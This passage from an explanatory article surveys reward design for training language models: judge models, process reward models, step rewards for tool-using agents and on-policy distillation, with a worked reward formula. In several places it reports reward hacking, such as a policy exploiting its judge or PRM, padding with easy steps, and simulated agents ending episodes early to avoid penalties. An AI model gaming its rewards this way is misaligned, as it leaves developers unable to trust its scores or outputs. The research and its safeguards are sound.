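The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the policy had learned real mathematics and not just how to get high scores from the judge. But the proofs were the best from a large search, and the experiments don't track expert grades during training, so some exploitation on ordinary samples could have gone unnoticed.

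PAPO's judge also had a reference solution, but training on the judge's score alone led to collapse. Tan and colleagues kept their judge fixed, while DeepSeek retrained its judge and had a second model review the judge's reports. These safeguards may explain the different outcomes, but DeepSeek also used a far larger policy, and no experiment has separated their effects from the effect of policy size.

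When DeepSeek faced a task that no rule could check, it returned to a learned reward and accepted the retraining it had cited as a drawback of PRMs, but it still didn't score individual steps. This suggests that DeepSeek had rejected PRMs partly because steps are hard to define and label, and not only because of the risk of reward hacking.

Both of DeepSeek's judging models follow rubrics, which are written criteria for each score. A rubric turns an outcome reward into a process reward only if developers apply its criteria to separate steps. It offers little protection if the judge applies it badly, as the medical experiment with a weak judge showed.

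### Rewards for an agent's actions

Steps are easier to define for an agent that uses tools, because each command is a separate action. *DeepTool* (2026), a method for training such agents, compares each action with a reference action. If the action has the right structure, its reward increases with how closely its text matches the reference. The method doesn't score the reasoning before the action, so that reasoning can take any form.

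*DeepTool* rewards individual steps, but no learned model sets the reward. The policy also can't gain by adding steps. At each point in the reference solution, training compares several attempts at the same next action, so the reference determines how many actions earn a reward. Choudhury's agent faced a similar comparison between possible responses, but a PRM scored them, and the agent still learned to exploit the PRM. Because *DeepTool* relies on references, its reward can penalise a good action just for differing from the expected one.

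### Token scores from a teacher

On-policy distillation gives more detailed feedback than a PRM because a fixed teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores every token of a response written by the student model. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use this method and report substantial gains. Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the Qwen3 recipe with a fraction of the computation that reinforcement learning requires.

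*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for a token as

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is log 2, or about +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is about −3.4.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares on-policy distillation to process reward modelling, because both give detailed feedback on text the student model wrote. But the teacher model's score measures how likely the teacher would be to write the same token, whether or not the reasoning is correct. Unlike a process reward model, the teacher hasn't learned to judge steps from labels.

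The formula has a built-in guard against padding. A PRM can keep giving 0.95 to the same easy line, but here the reward for a token falls to zero once the student writes it as often as the teacher would. The average reward over the student's choices can never be above zero. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 while the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The average reward is

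0.3 × log(0.6/0.3) + 0.7 × log(0.4/0.7) ≈ −0.18

The student does best when it matches the teacher exactly, so it has no reason to pad unless the teacher pads too.

Negative averages could instead reward the student for stopping early if the training code added up the rewards of all later tokens, much like the simulated agents that ended their episodes to avoid negative rewards. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the objective separately at each position in the text, which removes this incentive.

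The remaining danger is that the teacher may score the student's text badly, because the student can write passages that the teacher would rarely produce. The teacher may also prefer a plausible wrong solution to a correct one that takes an unfamiliar route. It may fail to penalize loops of repeated text, because both models may assign the next repetition a high probability, which makes the reward close to zero instead of clearly negative. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* therefore treats the teacher's scores as a reward that researchers need to test on the student's own responses. Where the correct answers are known, developers can also use them to decide when to trust the teacher, much as the gated methods do with a PRM.
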